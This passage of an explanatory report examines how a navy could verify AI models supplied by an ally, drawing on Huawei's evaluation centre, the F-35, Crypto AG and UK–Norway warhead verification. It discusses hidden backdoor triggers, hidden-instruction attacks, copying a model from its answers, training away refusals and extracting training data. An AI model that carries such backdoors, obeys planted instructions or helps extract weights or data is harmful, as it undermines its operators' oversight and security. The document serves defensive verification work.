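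A trial can measure how the crew responds when the model is wrong, which a test on stored images cannot. Organisers could insert 40 false labels into an exercise and count how many the watch officers correct. If they correct 36, their true correction rate is probably between 77 and 96 per cent. The exercise gives much weaker evidence about rare failures, since even 500 contacts without one would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 170, by the 3/n rule.

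### The same model on two allies' equipment

A model can pass every trial on the ally's ships and behave differently on the navy's, most obviously because the sensors differ. If one radar shows a 90-metre frigate as 90 pixels long and another as 45, the model receives a less detailed image from the second. Software that crops or resizes the image before it reaches the model can also differ between ships.

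Timing can matter too. Suppose the ship-recognition unit compares each radar label with an infrared image and waits up to half a second for the result. In a hot compartment the processor slows down to avoid overheating, the comparison takes 0.6 seconds, and the unit continues without the result. This is harmless if the screen shows "unconfirmed", but dangerous if it shows the radar label as confirmed. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article, describes a similar hypothetical missed deadline on two allied drones, but does not claim that any exercise has suffered such a failure.

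Differences in arithmetic are harder to see. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the top line, the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the enormous sum. Most differences inside a model are far smaller, but they can determine which of two almost equally likely words a language model outputs. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may then change.

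In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a language model and got 80 different answers. The runs used zero temperature, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token and so might be expected to give the same answer every time.

The main cause was the batch size, the number of requests that the server processed together. A server with more users forms larger batches, which can change how it divides up long sums and therefore how it rounds them. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this can happen on any kind of processor. The engineers replaced the routines for these sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built this fix into SGLang,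 a program for running language models.

The experiment measured whether the model repeats its answers in one set-up, not whether those answers are correct. If an officer asks the staff model for a ship's remaining fuel, 80 differently worded answers could all contain the right figure. After the fix, the model might give the same wrong figure 1,000 times. The fix also does not guarantee matching answers on a different chip.

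A sealed ship-recognition unit that handles one image at a time would avoid most of the batch-size problem, but a new processor or driver could still shift its scores slightly. Suppose the unit reports a warship when the score is above 0.5, and a new processor changes scores by at most 0.0001. Only images that scored between 0.4999 and 0.5001 could then get a different label. The navy can count how many of its test images fall in that range.

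The Eurasia Review article proposes replaying the same inputs on each ally's hardware while changing the workload, temperature limits and response times, one at a time and then together. Testers would accept different wording but not an action that the rules forbid. They would also record the numerical precision, drivers, time limits and fallback rules, because these can differ even when the model files match.

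### Which tests to repeat after an update

The article also recommends reassessment after material changes to the software and hardware that run a model. It does not specify which tests to repeat. For the navy's models, a reasonable division would be:

| What changed | What to repeat | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Performance, calibration and attack tests; search for backdoors | Private test images and pass marks |
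| Score needed to report a warship | Calculation of error rates from saved scores | The scores and the search for backdoors |
| Processor or driver | Replay of saved images; timing under load and heat | The search for backdoors, if the weights are identical |
| Radar or infrared camera | Performance tests on new recordings | The search for backdoors |
| Staff model's filter or standing instructions | Summary tests and hidden-instruction attacks | Inspection of the weights alone |

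The navy can reuse some of its evidence about version 3 when it tests version 4. If version 3 was right about a contact, version 4 can be wrong only if it gives a different answer. Therefore:

error rate of version 4 ≤ error rate of version 3 + rate at which they disagree

The navy can measure how often two versions of a model disagree without labelling the data. Suppose earlier tests put version 3's false-alarm rate at no more than 1.7 per cent. The navy runs versions 3 and 4 on 10,000 unlabelled contacts, nearly all of them civilian, and they disagree on 20. The true disagreement rate is then probably no more than 0.3 per cent. Adding the two limits gives a limit of about 2 per cent for version 4's false-alarm rate. Each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the combined limit holds with at least 90 per cent. Analysts can also examine the 20 disagreements individually instead of labelling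 all 10,000 contacts.

This shortcut does not work for rare failures. If the navy requires fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 encounters, a possible disagreement rate of 3 in 1,000 exceeds the limit. The shortcut also would not reveal a new backdoor.

### Who may install a change

An approval should specify the model version and use it covers. For the ship-recognition model, it would list the hashes of the weights and software, the warship threshold, the approved sensors and waters, the permitted tasks and an expiry date. The ally's digital signature shows where an update came from, but the unit should also require the navy's signature before it loads anything. Otherwise the ally could change the model at sea without the navy's consent. Foreign buyers of the F-35 fighter have a similar worry because they depend on American software.

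Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, likewise want the state that uses a model to decide when to upgrade it. They would let the state "pin" a version (keep using it until the state chooses to change) and return to an earlier one if an update causes trouble. They warn that even a beneficial update can change the errors a model makes or the requests it refuses.

If the ally discovers a dangerous fault, continuing to use the faulty model until the repaired one is fully tested could be worse than updating at once. The navy could immediately switch off the affected function or return to an earlier version without the fault, then install the repaired model after testing it. The contract should require the ally to report such faults promptly and to support the pinned version until the tests are complete.

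Retraining during a mission, as in the AUKUS trials, leaves no time for full testing of the new model. The navy could approve the retraining procedure in advance, for a limited task, and have the unit run the model on a fixed set of images before loading the new weights. But a model that has just learned to recognise a new landing craft might have become worse at recognising ferries, and a perfect score on 300 ferry images would rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent. The crew should treat the retrained model's labels as provisional and reload the approved version after the mission.

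### What service records add

A useful log records the image or a reference to it, the model's version, label and confidence, the conditions, what the officer decided and what the vessel turned out to be. It should include near misses, in which the model made a dangerous mistake that somebody corrected in time.

The navy can use logs to find common faults quickly. Twenty false alarms a month add up to 240 in a year, enough for it to notice if most of them happened in ice or came from one ship's radar.

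Missed warships are harder to count because nobody investigates a contact that the model labels a trawler. At the rates in the earlier example, the model misses one warship every two months. A patrol that checked a random 5 per cent of contacts would find one of these misses about every 40 months. Later comparing all the labels with port logs and radio identification would find more, although a warship whose crew wants to stay hidden may appear in neither.

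Evidence about rare failures accumulates slowly. One navy would need about 250 years of ferry encounters to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and ten navies with similar traffic that pooled their records would need 25 years. But if the ally replaces the model every six weeks, each version meets only about 1,400 ferries across all ten fleets. Even if no failures occur, those encounters can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 460 for that version.

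Near misses help because they happen more often than serious failures. The ten navies could count the ferries that the model called warships with 70 per cent confidence, without waiting for a mistake made with 95 per cent. A rise in that count after an update would be a good reason to investigate, although nobody could calculate the rate of the worst failure from it. Peacetime records would also contain few attempts to deceive the model, since an enemy with a secret trigger would probably save it for a war.

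AUKUS is an example of allies sharing this kind of evidence. In June 2026, the British minister Luke Pollard said that the AI algorithms developed for patrol aircraft would fly on Britain's P-8s "in the future", and that Britain was meanwhile receiving data and operational lessons from its partners' use of them (Parallel Parliament, *Boeing P-8*, 2026). He did not say whether the data and lessons included failures or near misses.

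An incident report can be useful without the original image. The navy could tell the ally that version 4 mistook a car ferry for a frigate in light ice at medium distance, and leave out the ship's position and the exact range. The ally could then look for similar images in its own collection. If it couldn't reproduce the mistake, the two sides would have to decide whether to examine the original image together under guard.

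### Who owns the logs?

The contract has to specify who owns the records and who can read them, because the party that holds them may not own them. If the staff model runs on the ally's computers, the ally holds the model's logs. If the ship-recognition unit writes its log in an encrypted format, the navy may have the unit but be unable to read the log.

Wei and Shu would leave logging to the state that uses the model. That seems right, since the logs describe that state's operations and it needs them as evidence after an accident. The navy should own the logs, keep a readable copy and choose which parts to release. It could also record the unit's inputs and outputs with separate equipment, so that it doesn't rely on the ally's software for evidence of the ally's mistakes. In return, the ally could reasonably require prompt reports of serious faults and limits on sharing confidence scores,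 since thousands of them might help others copy the model.

### Fielding a model on limited evidence

The navy may need to use a model before it has years of service records. It can start with tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as sorting old recordings, then let the model advise officers in open water, and in icy waters only after tests there. The staff model could summarise fuel returns while officers still choose targets without it.

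Keeping a human decision reduces the risk, but by less than a simple multiplication suggests. Suppose the model mistakes a ferry for a warship in 1 of 200 encounters in fog and 1 of 2,000 in clear weather. Officers fail to catch half of these mistakes in fog and 5 per cent in clear weather. If a tenth of encounters happen in fog, the share in which both fail is:

0.1 × 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00027

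The chance that the model and the officers both fail is about 1 in 3,700. Multiplying their average failure rates would give about 1 in 11,000, which is too low because fog makes both more likely to fail.

The officer also needs enough time and information to disagree. Wei and Shu want people to be able to reject an output without disrupting their work, see which model and version produced it, and refer doubtful cases to someone more senior. No output should trigger an attack by itself. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the Australian air force's responsible AI lead, described the software on the country's P-8A as "a helper, not a decider".

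A replacement supplier protects the navy if the ally withdraws the model or makes an unacceptable change. Wei and Shu began from the 2026 public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions on military uses of Anthropic's models. They propose that the state own the software that distributes tasks, applies rules and records decisions, with each supplier's model as a replaceable part. All the models would give answers in a common format. They say a buyer should check whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

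Wei and Shu proposed this but ran no experiment to test it. They promote their own framework, the Energetic Paradigm, but withhold its internal methods as trade secrets, so readers cannot check how well it would work. Two models can share a format without being equally safe, so the navy would have to test the replacement as thoroughly as the original and keep testing it after updates. Otherwise, it might have to switch to an unapproved model in a crisis.

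Replacing the staff model is fairly realistic because several companies sell language models that can summarise reports. The ally may be the only state willing to supply a ship-recognition model trained on suitable classified images, but the navy could train a simpler model on its own recordings, even if it recognised only broad types of vessel. The navy should also have crews practise identifying contacts with the model switched off.

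## Earlier cases of states checking foreign technology

The AUKUS governments have published no error rates from their trials, so most evidence on how well one state can check another's technology comes from older equipment. Britain had inspectors read a Chinese telecoms supplier's source code. America's partners bought a fighter jet without being able to inspect its code, and many governments trusted cipher machines that the CIA secretly controlled. Britain and Norway worked out how to check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

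### Huawei's evaluation centre

In November 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), to examine the equipment it sold to British telephone and internet companies. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products they examined. From 2014, an Oversight Board supervised the centre, chaired by a senior British cyber official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

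The inspectors could read source code, the instructions that programmers write. Few buyers get such deep access, even from suppliers in friendly countries.

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the network operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors in software that outsiders could reach.

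The next year, the inspectors found such serious flaws in broadband equipment that operators had to take extraordinary measures. Huawei repaired the flaws, but the repair added a command that switched off other protections, as the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes.

### Matching the code to the equipment

The inspectors had trouble proving that they had read the right code. Telecoms equipment does not run source code directly. A program called a compiler first turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. To link the two, the inspectors had to establish what the Board called binary equivalence:

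1. Huawei delivers the complete source code and the tools for building the product.
2. The inspectors build the product themselves in Banbury.
3. They compare their binary with the one that Huawei's engineers in China released.
4. They explain any differences.
5. They confirm that the British networks run that release.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. The full code appears to have arrived only in 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board noted that every new package contained more code than before. Yet in its *2016 Annual Report*, the Board had told the government that HCSEC's work gave assurance that any risks had been "sufficiently mitigated".

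Even with all the code, the inspectors struggled to confirm that it matched Huawei's binaries. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code. By early 2019, Huawei and the inspectors had achieved a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could deploy that version. The inspectors verified eight builds during 2019, but each one took a special effort, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain that effort.

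From 2018, the Board therefore offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. It also blamed the quality of Huawei's engineering and warned that matching code to binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* supports this warning, reporting that Huawei had met expectations on binary equivalence during 2020 but that the quality of its products had not improved overall.

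The 2019 report records the NCSC's belief that the defects found so far did not result from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) presented the report as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors, although the report contains no such finding. The NCSC's belief is evidence in Huawei's favour, but it concerns only those defects, and the inspectors could not yet show that the code they had searched was the code in use.

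### What carries over from Huawei

Part of the matching problem is easier for AI. The weights are the file that the computer loads, so a navy that has inspected them can compare hashes without rebuilding anything. However, the software that crops each radar image and feeds it to the model is an ordinary program. If the ally shows the navy the source code for this software, the navy will have to rebuild the program from it, as the inspectors in Banbury did.

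Tracing a model's weights back to its training data is harder than matching a compiled program to its source code. Two training runs on the same images usually produce different weights. Unless the ally recorded and fixed every source of variation, an inspector could only check that a retrained model behaves much like the delivered one.

Reading the weights also reveals less than reading code. An engineer can recognize a default password in a program as dangerous. No single weight has a meaning like that, so inspectors have to rely on the statistical methods described earlier, which miss some backdoors.

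The incomplete deliveries are a warning for anyone inspecting an ally's training data, because the archive might look complete and still lack a third of the images. An inspector can look for gaps by comparing the archive with what the model has learned. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the neighbour's corvettes but the archive contains no images of them, the ally has left out some images or its developers started from another model. The ally may have an innocent explanation, as Huawei's delivery team perhaps did, but the inspector should ask for it before signing the report.

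Frequent changes to a model would make checking even harder. In 2019, Britain's four operators used five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station. The centre had to examine each one and could not rely on other countries' findings, because it had no evidence that they used the same versions. The NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years. A model that changes every six weeks would go through about 17 versions in that time.

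American trade restrictions also disrupted the work in 2019. They covered the centre itself, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and delayed some of its tools. Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company the following year. Meanwhile, Huawei replaced American components with others that the inspectors did not know. The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, signed in October 2022, describes adequate assurance for products with such components as "potentially impossible". It also lists the risk that Chinese law could be used to plant covert functions in the equipment. The government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

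An ally has less reason to sabotage the navy's equipment, so the case for a ban does not apply here. But a changing product would be just as hard to inspect if it came from a friendly supplier.

### The F-35: using an aircraft without its code

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that several allies helped fund and develop, with Britain as the largest foreign partner. A minister explained in Hansard's *Joint Strike Fighter* that the companies that did the work owned the intellectual property, but the Ministry of Defence could use it for the programme.

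British politicians worried that this would not be enough. In December 2006, the House of Commons Defence Committee demanded all the technical information Britain needed to operate the aircraft independently, as DefenceTalk's *US reluctance to share technical knowledge threatens joint strike fighter program* reports. If the United States did not give these assurances by the end of the year, the committee wanted the ministry to concentrate on a "Plan B". Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme, according to FlightGlobal.

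In 2006, Lord Drayson, Britain's procurement minister, signed an agreement on the Joint Strike Fighter. He said that he had received the necessary assurances on technology transfer and that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft (*Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal*, 2006).

The dispute reopened in late 2009, when the Pentagon said it would not share the source code. The British ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to receive the rest, according to Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. Both governments could claim to be keeping the 2006 agreement because "operational sovereignty" does not specify which files a buyer receives, so the navy's contract should list them.

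### Mission data and replaceable parts

An F-35 identifies a radar or missile system partly by comparing its signals with a library called mission data. The United States keeps the program that makes the comparison, but partner countries can prepare their own libraries, so they can add local threats without reading the program. Britain and Australia shared a laboratory for this work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy shared another there.

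An ally could design the ship-recognition model in a similar way. Instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers, the model would turn each image x into a list of numbers, g(x). The library would hold a typical list, c, for each class of vessel, and the unit would report the closest match:

label = the class k for which the distance between g(x) and cₖ is smallest

The navy could photograph the neighbour's new corvette, compute its list of numbers and add it to the library. The ally would not need to release any images or learn which vessel the navy had added. The new entry could change an image's label only if the image was closer to it than to every old entry, whereas retraining could change any label. The navy could run its 5,000 test images again to see exactly which answers the entry had changed.

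This design is limited because the ally's data still determine g, and the fighter's library probably has the same limit. If the model did not learn in training to tell two hull shapes apart, their lists of numbers will be almost the same, and no library entry can separate them. A backdoor in g would also remain after any change to the library.

### The kill-switch question

In 2025, tension between Europe and the United States over NATO and Ukraine revived speculation that Washington could disable allied F-35s remotely. UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms operational independence of F-35 fleet* found no evidence of such a "kill switch", but noted that the aircraft rely on shared computer networks for logistics and maintenance.

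That December, the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain could fly its F-35s whenever and wherever it chose, according to the Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (2025). He also said that Britain understood the aircraft well enough to assess the risks against national law and the Geneva Convention. UK Defence Journal reports that Lord Coaker gave a similar answer in the House of Lords, rejecting the kill-switch claim.

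These answers are plausible, but the ministers published no technical evidence for them. A partner without the source code could not prove by flying the aircraft that no secret command exists, for the same reason that the navy cannot rule out a rare trigger by testing. Even without such a command, the United States could make the aircraft gradually less useful by withholding spare parts, maintenance data and software updates.

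The navy can test for some forms of dependence on the ally. It could run the ship-recognition unit for a month without any outside connection, then set its clock forward five years to see whether a licence expires. A staff model running on the ally's computers would fail the first test immediately because it needs a connection to them. The ally could switch it off without hiding anything inside it.

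### Crypto AG: an ally with a motive

Crypto AG, based in Zug, Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, according to Swissinfo. Buyers trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The Guardian (2020), citing the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that weaknesses in the company's products let the two agencies read the messages of "adversaries and allies alike". The Post named Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, all now members of NATO, among the customers.

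The details came from the two agencies' internal histories, which may exaggerate their successes, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry independently confirmed the central facts. According to SecurityWeek, the inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, and that the company had exported "vulnerable" machines for years.

A weakened cipher can appear to its users to work normally. As a hypothetical example, suppose a cipher machine has 2⁸⁰ possible settings and an eavesdropper can try a billion a second. Trying them all would take about 38 million years. If the designer has hidden a shortcut that rules out all but 2⁴⁰ settings, someone who knows it needs only about 18 minutes. Messages still arrive intact and the intended reader can still decode them, so years of faultless service would not reveal the shortcut.

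The buyers owned the machines and could open them, and nobody could replace a machine in a locked embassy without entering the building. But most buyers probably lacked the mathematicians to analyse the cipher and depended on the company to explain its own product.

According to the Washington Post's account of the CIA history, Argentina suspected after the Falklands War in 1982 that its Crypto AG encryption machines were compromised. The company sent an expert who was secretly working with American intelligence. He blamed an older device and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

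Swiss intelligence did learn that the exported machines were weak, then gathered technical details of the encryption so that it could read the messages too. However, the Swiss government did not find out about the arrangement until late 2019. A third country that discovers a fault in the ally's model might also keep quiet and exploit it, so the navy should not assume that a model is sound just because other countries use it and none has complained.

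Sometimes the weakness was in the instructions. According to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*, the company's first machine, from 1952, was so good that American intelligence had a special manual produced so that certain customers would use codes that were easy to break. An inspector who took that machine apart would have found nothing wrong. For the staff model, the equivalent is a standing instruction or a recommended setting. For the ship-recognition model, it could be the advice on which warship threshold to use. The navy should test these instructions and settings as part of the product.

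The case shows that an ally can be willing and able to tamper with what it sells. It is weak evidence of how often allies do so, because it is famous for being unusual and other successes may still be secret. A navy should assume a risk above zero and check whether its decision would change if that risk were 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

The motive also depends on the product. A weak cipher machine gave its makers a steady supply of secrets. The staff model would give the ally the same if it runs on the ally's computers, because the ally could read the documents without a backdoor. A backdoor in the ship-recognition model would give the ally much less. It could hide the ally's ships from the navy, but it might also make the model fail when the two fleets fight side by side, and an enemy that discovered the trigger could use it against both.

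### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007, Britain and Norway began researching how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. According to Hoibraten (2011), this was the first collaboration on dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons (Britain) and one without (Norway). The partners started with a single warhead, which they considered the easiest task.

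Britain could not let Norway look inside the warhead, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire nuclear weapons and Britain had its own secrets to protect. The navy's ally is in a similar position if its laws forbid it to release classified images, however much it trusts the navy.

The partners worked on two solutions. Under managed access, inspectors visit a sensitive site while the hosts cover equipment, restrict their route and control what they carry. The other was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and reports only whether it has an agreed property. In outline, the device works like this:

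1. The host places the object, in a closed container, in front of a radiation detector.
2. The detector records gamma rays. Each radioactive material emits them at characteristic energies, so the full record could reveal secrets about the object.
3. A processor inside the device compares the record with a rule that both sides have approved.
4. The device shows a green light if the object meets the rule and a red one if it does not. Nothing else leaves the box.

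For the trials, the partners used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal found in hospitals and industry, instead of weapon material. Cobalt-60 emits gamma rays at two known energies, 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts, so the device could check for a peak at each.

A yes-or-no answer reveals very little once, but repeated questions add up. If inspectors could change the rule and ask whether some quantity was above one half of its possible range, then above a quarter or three quarters, and so on, each answer would halve the remaining range. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth:

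1 / 2¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024

The two sides therefore have to fix both the rule and the number of measurements in advance. The same is true for the ship-recognition model. An ally that will not release the model's exact recognition rate could still reasonably say whether the model recognises at least 90 per cent of frigates, but not if the navy may then ask about 91, 92 and 93 per cent, because the answers would narrow down the rate.

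### How both sides can trust the box

The inspectors may fear that a device built by the host always shows green, while the host may fear that one built by the inspectors secretly stores the measurements. After the device has examined a real warhead, its memory might contain secrets, so the host will not let the inspectors take the device home and examine it.

The UK government calls this requirement equipment authentication. Both parties must approve the equipment, which has to meet an agreed specification, be unable to acquire sensitive information and perform only its agreed tasks. For this reason, the British and Norwegian teams designed the hardware and software together, so neither had to accept a finished device from the other.

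Even if both sides design a device together, somebody could alter a particular copy afterwards. As with purpose-built chips, the two sides can pick one of several copies at random and let the inspectors take the others apart. They can also test the chosen device on known materials before and after the measurement. These tests reveal a broken detector or a light that is always green, but a device with a hidden switch could pass them and still give a false result on the real object.

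A trusted execution environment raises a more complicated version of the same problem. Two teams of engineers can completely understand a gamma-ray detector with a few simple circuits. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and usually neither ally designed it. An information barrier for a neural network would therefore be harder to trust than the box for warheads, even though both output only one word.

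### What the exercises showed

Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspections with their roles reversed. In 2008 and 2009, Norway played "Torland", a state with nuclear weapons, while Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". Britain hosted in 2010. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, was the independent observer (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The aim was to explore the problems without spreading weapon secrets (UK-Norway Initiative, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*), and Norway could not reveal warhead secrets because it had no warheads.

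The navy and its ally could copy this at little cost. They could practise with an unclassified model that recognises merchant ships, with the navy acting as the supplier first, and find the gaps in their procedures before anyone uses the classified images.

The exercises did not show that the system would detect cheating, because they used a stand-in and the volunteers on both sides wanted the method to work. A green light confirms only that the object has the property specified in the rule. A host could get a green light by putting the right material in an empty casing, so inspectors need other evidence that the object is a warhead.

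Inspectors also need to track the weapon. The British government uses the term "chain of custody" for the seals and monitored storage that link the items leaving the dismantlement process to the object that entered it. A seal cannot show where an object was before it was sealed, so the chain has to start where the weapon was in service.

Reistad and Elbahtimy, in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, conclude that the need for secrecy probably makes complete confidence impossible or very hard to reach. The same is probably true of an ally's AI model, although the navy can test a model thousands of times, while inspectors cannot test a warhead.

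### Deep access and the right item

The four cases differ in how deep the access was and in whether anyone linked the inspected item to the one in use:

| Case | Was the access deep enough? | Was the inspected item the one in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Enough to find hundreds of faults, but not to rule out a hidden function | Unproven for years; verified for eight builds in 2019 |
| F-35 | Enough for partners to prepare mission data, but not to check the main program | Partners test the aircraft they fly, but cannot trace its software to the source code |
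| Crypto AG | Enough to open the machine; most buyers probably lacked the skill to analyse the cipher | Yes, since buyers held the machines, though a manual could weaken one |
| UK–Norway Initiative | Limited on purpose to one agreed property | Only from the point where the seals began, and only in exercises |

The inspectors who examined Huawei's technology had the deepest access, but for years they could not say whether their findings applied to the equipment in British networks. Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, knew exactly which machine they were using but could not tell that its encryption was weak.

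A navy with a sealed unit is in a position closer to that of Crypto AG's customers. It can be fairly sure which unit it tested, particularly if it controls every update, but it cannot see how the model works. If the ally lets a cleared inspector read the training data and weights at the ally's site, the navy's position is closer to that of the inspectors in Banbury. It can rely on the inspector's findings much less until someone checks that those weights have the same hash as the file on the ships. This check takes minutes and reveals nothing about the training images, so the navy should insist on it before negotiating for deeper access.

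## What each depth of verification costs in secrecy

Comparing two hashes reveals nothing about the training images, but most other checks reveal something. When the navy asks for more access, it is asking its ally to give up a secret, and it may reveal some of its own secrets by using that access. Political scientists have studied a similar exchange between rivals who inspect each other's weapons.

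### The trade-off in arms control

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

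Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is what the state gains from success, and k is what the attempt costs. S is the value of the agreement, which the state loses if the other state finds out. A successful attempt soon becomes obvious, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an unsuccessful one.

If λ is 0.1, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 20, the condition becomes 2 + 18τ ≥ 5, so τ must be at least 1/6. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it misses most attempts.

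Opening up further makes cheating easier to catch but gives the monitoring state more to exploit. Past a certain point, that state would gain more by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has seen, than by keeping the agreement. The two states can agree on inspections only if:

lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

Whether any value of τ meets both limits depends on which other secrets the inspection could expose. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed inspectors at that office's sites even after it had suspended its programmes, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The navy should therefore be careful about inferring from an ally's refusal that the ally is hiding a safety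 problem.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded partly because negotiators narrowed what inspections had to establish. Neither superpower would accept inspections without limits on place or time. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

### From rivals to allies

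An ally is unlikely to fear that the navy will attack it. It worries that secrets will leak from the navy to an enemy, that its developer will lose a commercial advantage, and that the two countries may one day fall out. For an access arrangement a, the two requirements become:

r(a) ≤ r\* and c(a) ≤ b

The navy's remaining risk after using the access, r(a), must not exceed r\*, the most risk it will tolerate for the intended use. The ally's expected loss from the disclosure, c(a), must not exceed b, its benefit from supplying the model.

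The risk that allies will later fall out is easy to underestimate. If two allies have a 1 per cent chance of falling out in any year, they have about an 18 per cent chance of doing so within 20 years (1 − 0.99²⁰). Images that reveal a sensor's limits could still be sensitive by then, and the ally can't take back what the navy has seen.

The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections could expose stocks of war material that had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it. The navy's ally might similarly refuse to open its image archive because the archive holds less than the ally has led the navy to believe.

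The comparison with arms control is weak in several places:

- Monitoring that catches one attempt in six may deter a saboteur, but it would miss most honest labelling errors, and no penalty deters a mistake that the developer doesn't know about.
- The model assumes that monitoring never accuses an innocent state. Backdoor detectors often raise false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make agreements harder to sustain.
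- It treats openness as a single scale. Access to an AI model isn't like that, since a hash identifies the file without revealing its contents, while a thousand training images reveal a great deal and don't show which file is on the ships.
- Rivals who fail to agree may end up in an arms race or a war. A navy that fails to agree can buy another model or keep using binoculars.

The last two differences make agreement easier for allies. For each safety question, the navy can look for the arrangement that exposes the fewest neighbouring secrets, as the missile negotiators did.

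### What queries give away

Black-box access protects the weights only partly, because the model's answers can serve as training data for another model. The navy could run 100,000 unlabelled radar recordings through the ally's model and train its own model g to imitate the answers:

minimise over φ: (1/n) Σ L( g(xᵢ; φ), f(xᵢ; θ) )

This is ordinary training with the ally's model f in place of the human analysts. The copy would be imperfect and would repeat many of the original's mistakes, but the navy could keep it if the ally withdrew the original.

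*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) also describes attacks that test whether a particular example was in the training data, or extract training examples from a model's answers. It concludes that withholding weights does little to stop the spread of military AI, because attackers can work through a public connection. This conclusion is too strong for the ship-recognition model, which has no public connection, but it applies better to the staff model if the developers built it from a commercial product.

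More detailed answers can leak more information. An answer that names one of four vessel types carries at most 2 bits. Confidence scores for 50 vessel classes, each to four decimal places, could carry up to about 650 bits. The navy needs confidence scores to check calibration, but whole percentages would be precise enough for most of this and would halve the maximum leak.

The scores a language model gives to every word in its vocabulary can also reveal part of its design. The model computes them by multiplying a short internal list of d numbers by a fixed table, so every full list of scores is a combination of the same d patterns. Someone who collects more than d full lists can work out d, which is a measure of the model's size. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on commercial models in 2024.

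### What weights give away

A customer that holds the weights can query the model without limit, retrain it for another purpose or train away its refusals, all without the supplier's knowledge. If ten navies each hold a copy and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is almost 10 per cent. The supplier may therefore refuse the tenth customer access that it gave the first.

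People with access to a model's weights can also extract some of its training data, though how much varies greatly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 14 models and 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book so completely that prompting it with the book's opening words produced nearly all the rest.

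A low average rate of leakage doesn't protect the ally if the one document that leaks is a war plan. Famous books are an exception to the low average, probably because their text appears many times in training data. If that is right, standing orders quoted in hundreds of staff documents are more likely to leak than a report that appears once, and the developers should remove repeated passages before training.

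The ship-recognition model differs because it outputs labels, not pictures. An attacker can search for an image that the model confidently labels as a particular frigate, but the result is often a blurred composite. The list of vessel classes may be a more damaging leak. Anyone with the weights can probably read it from the last layer or the accompanying files.

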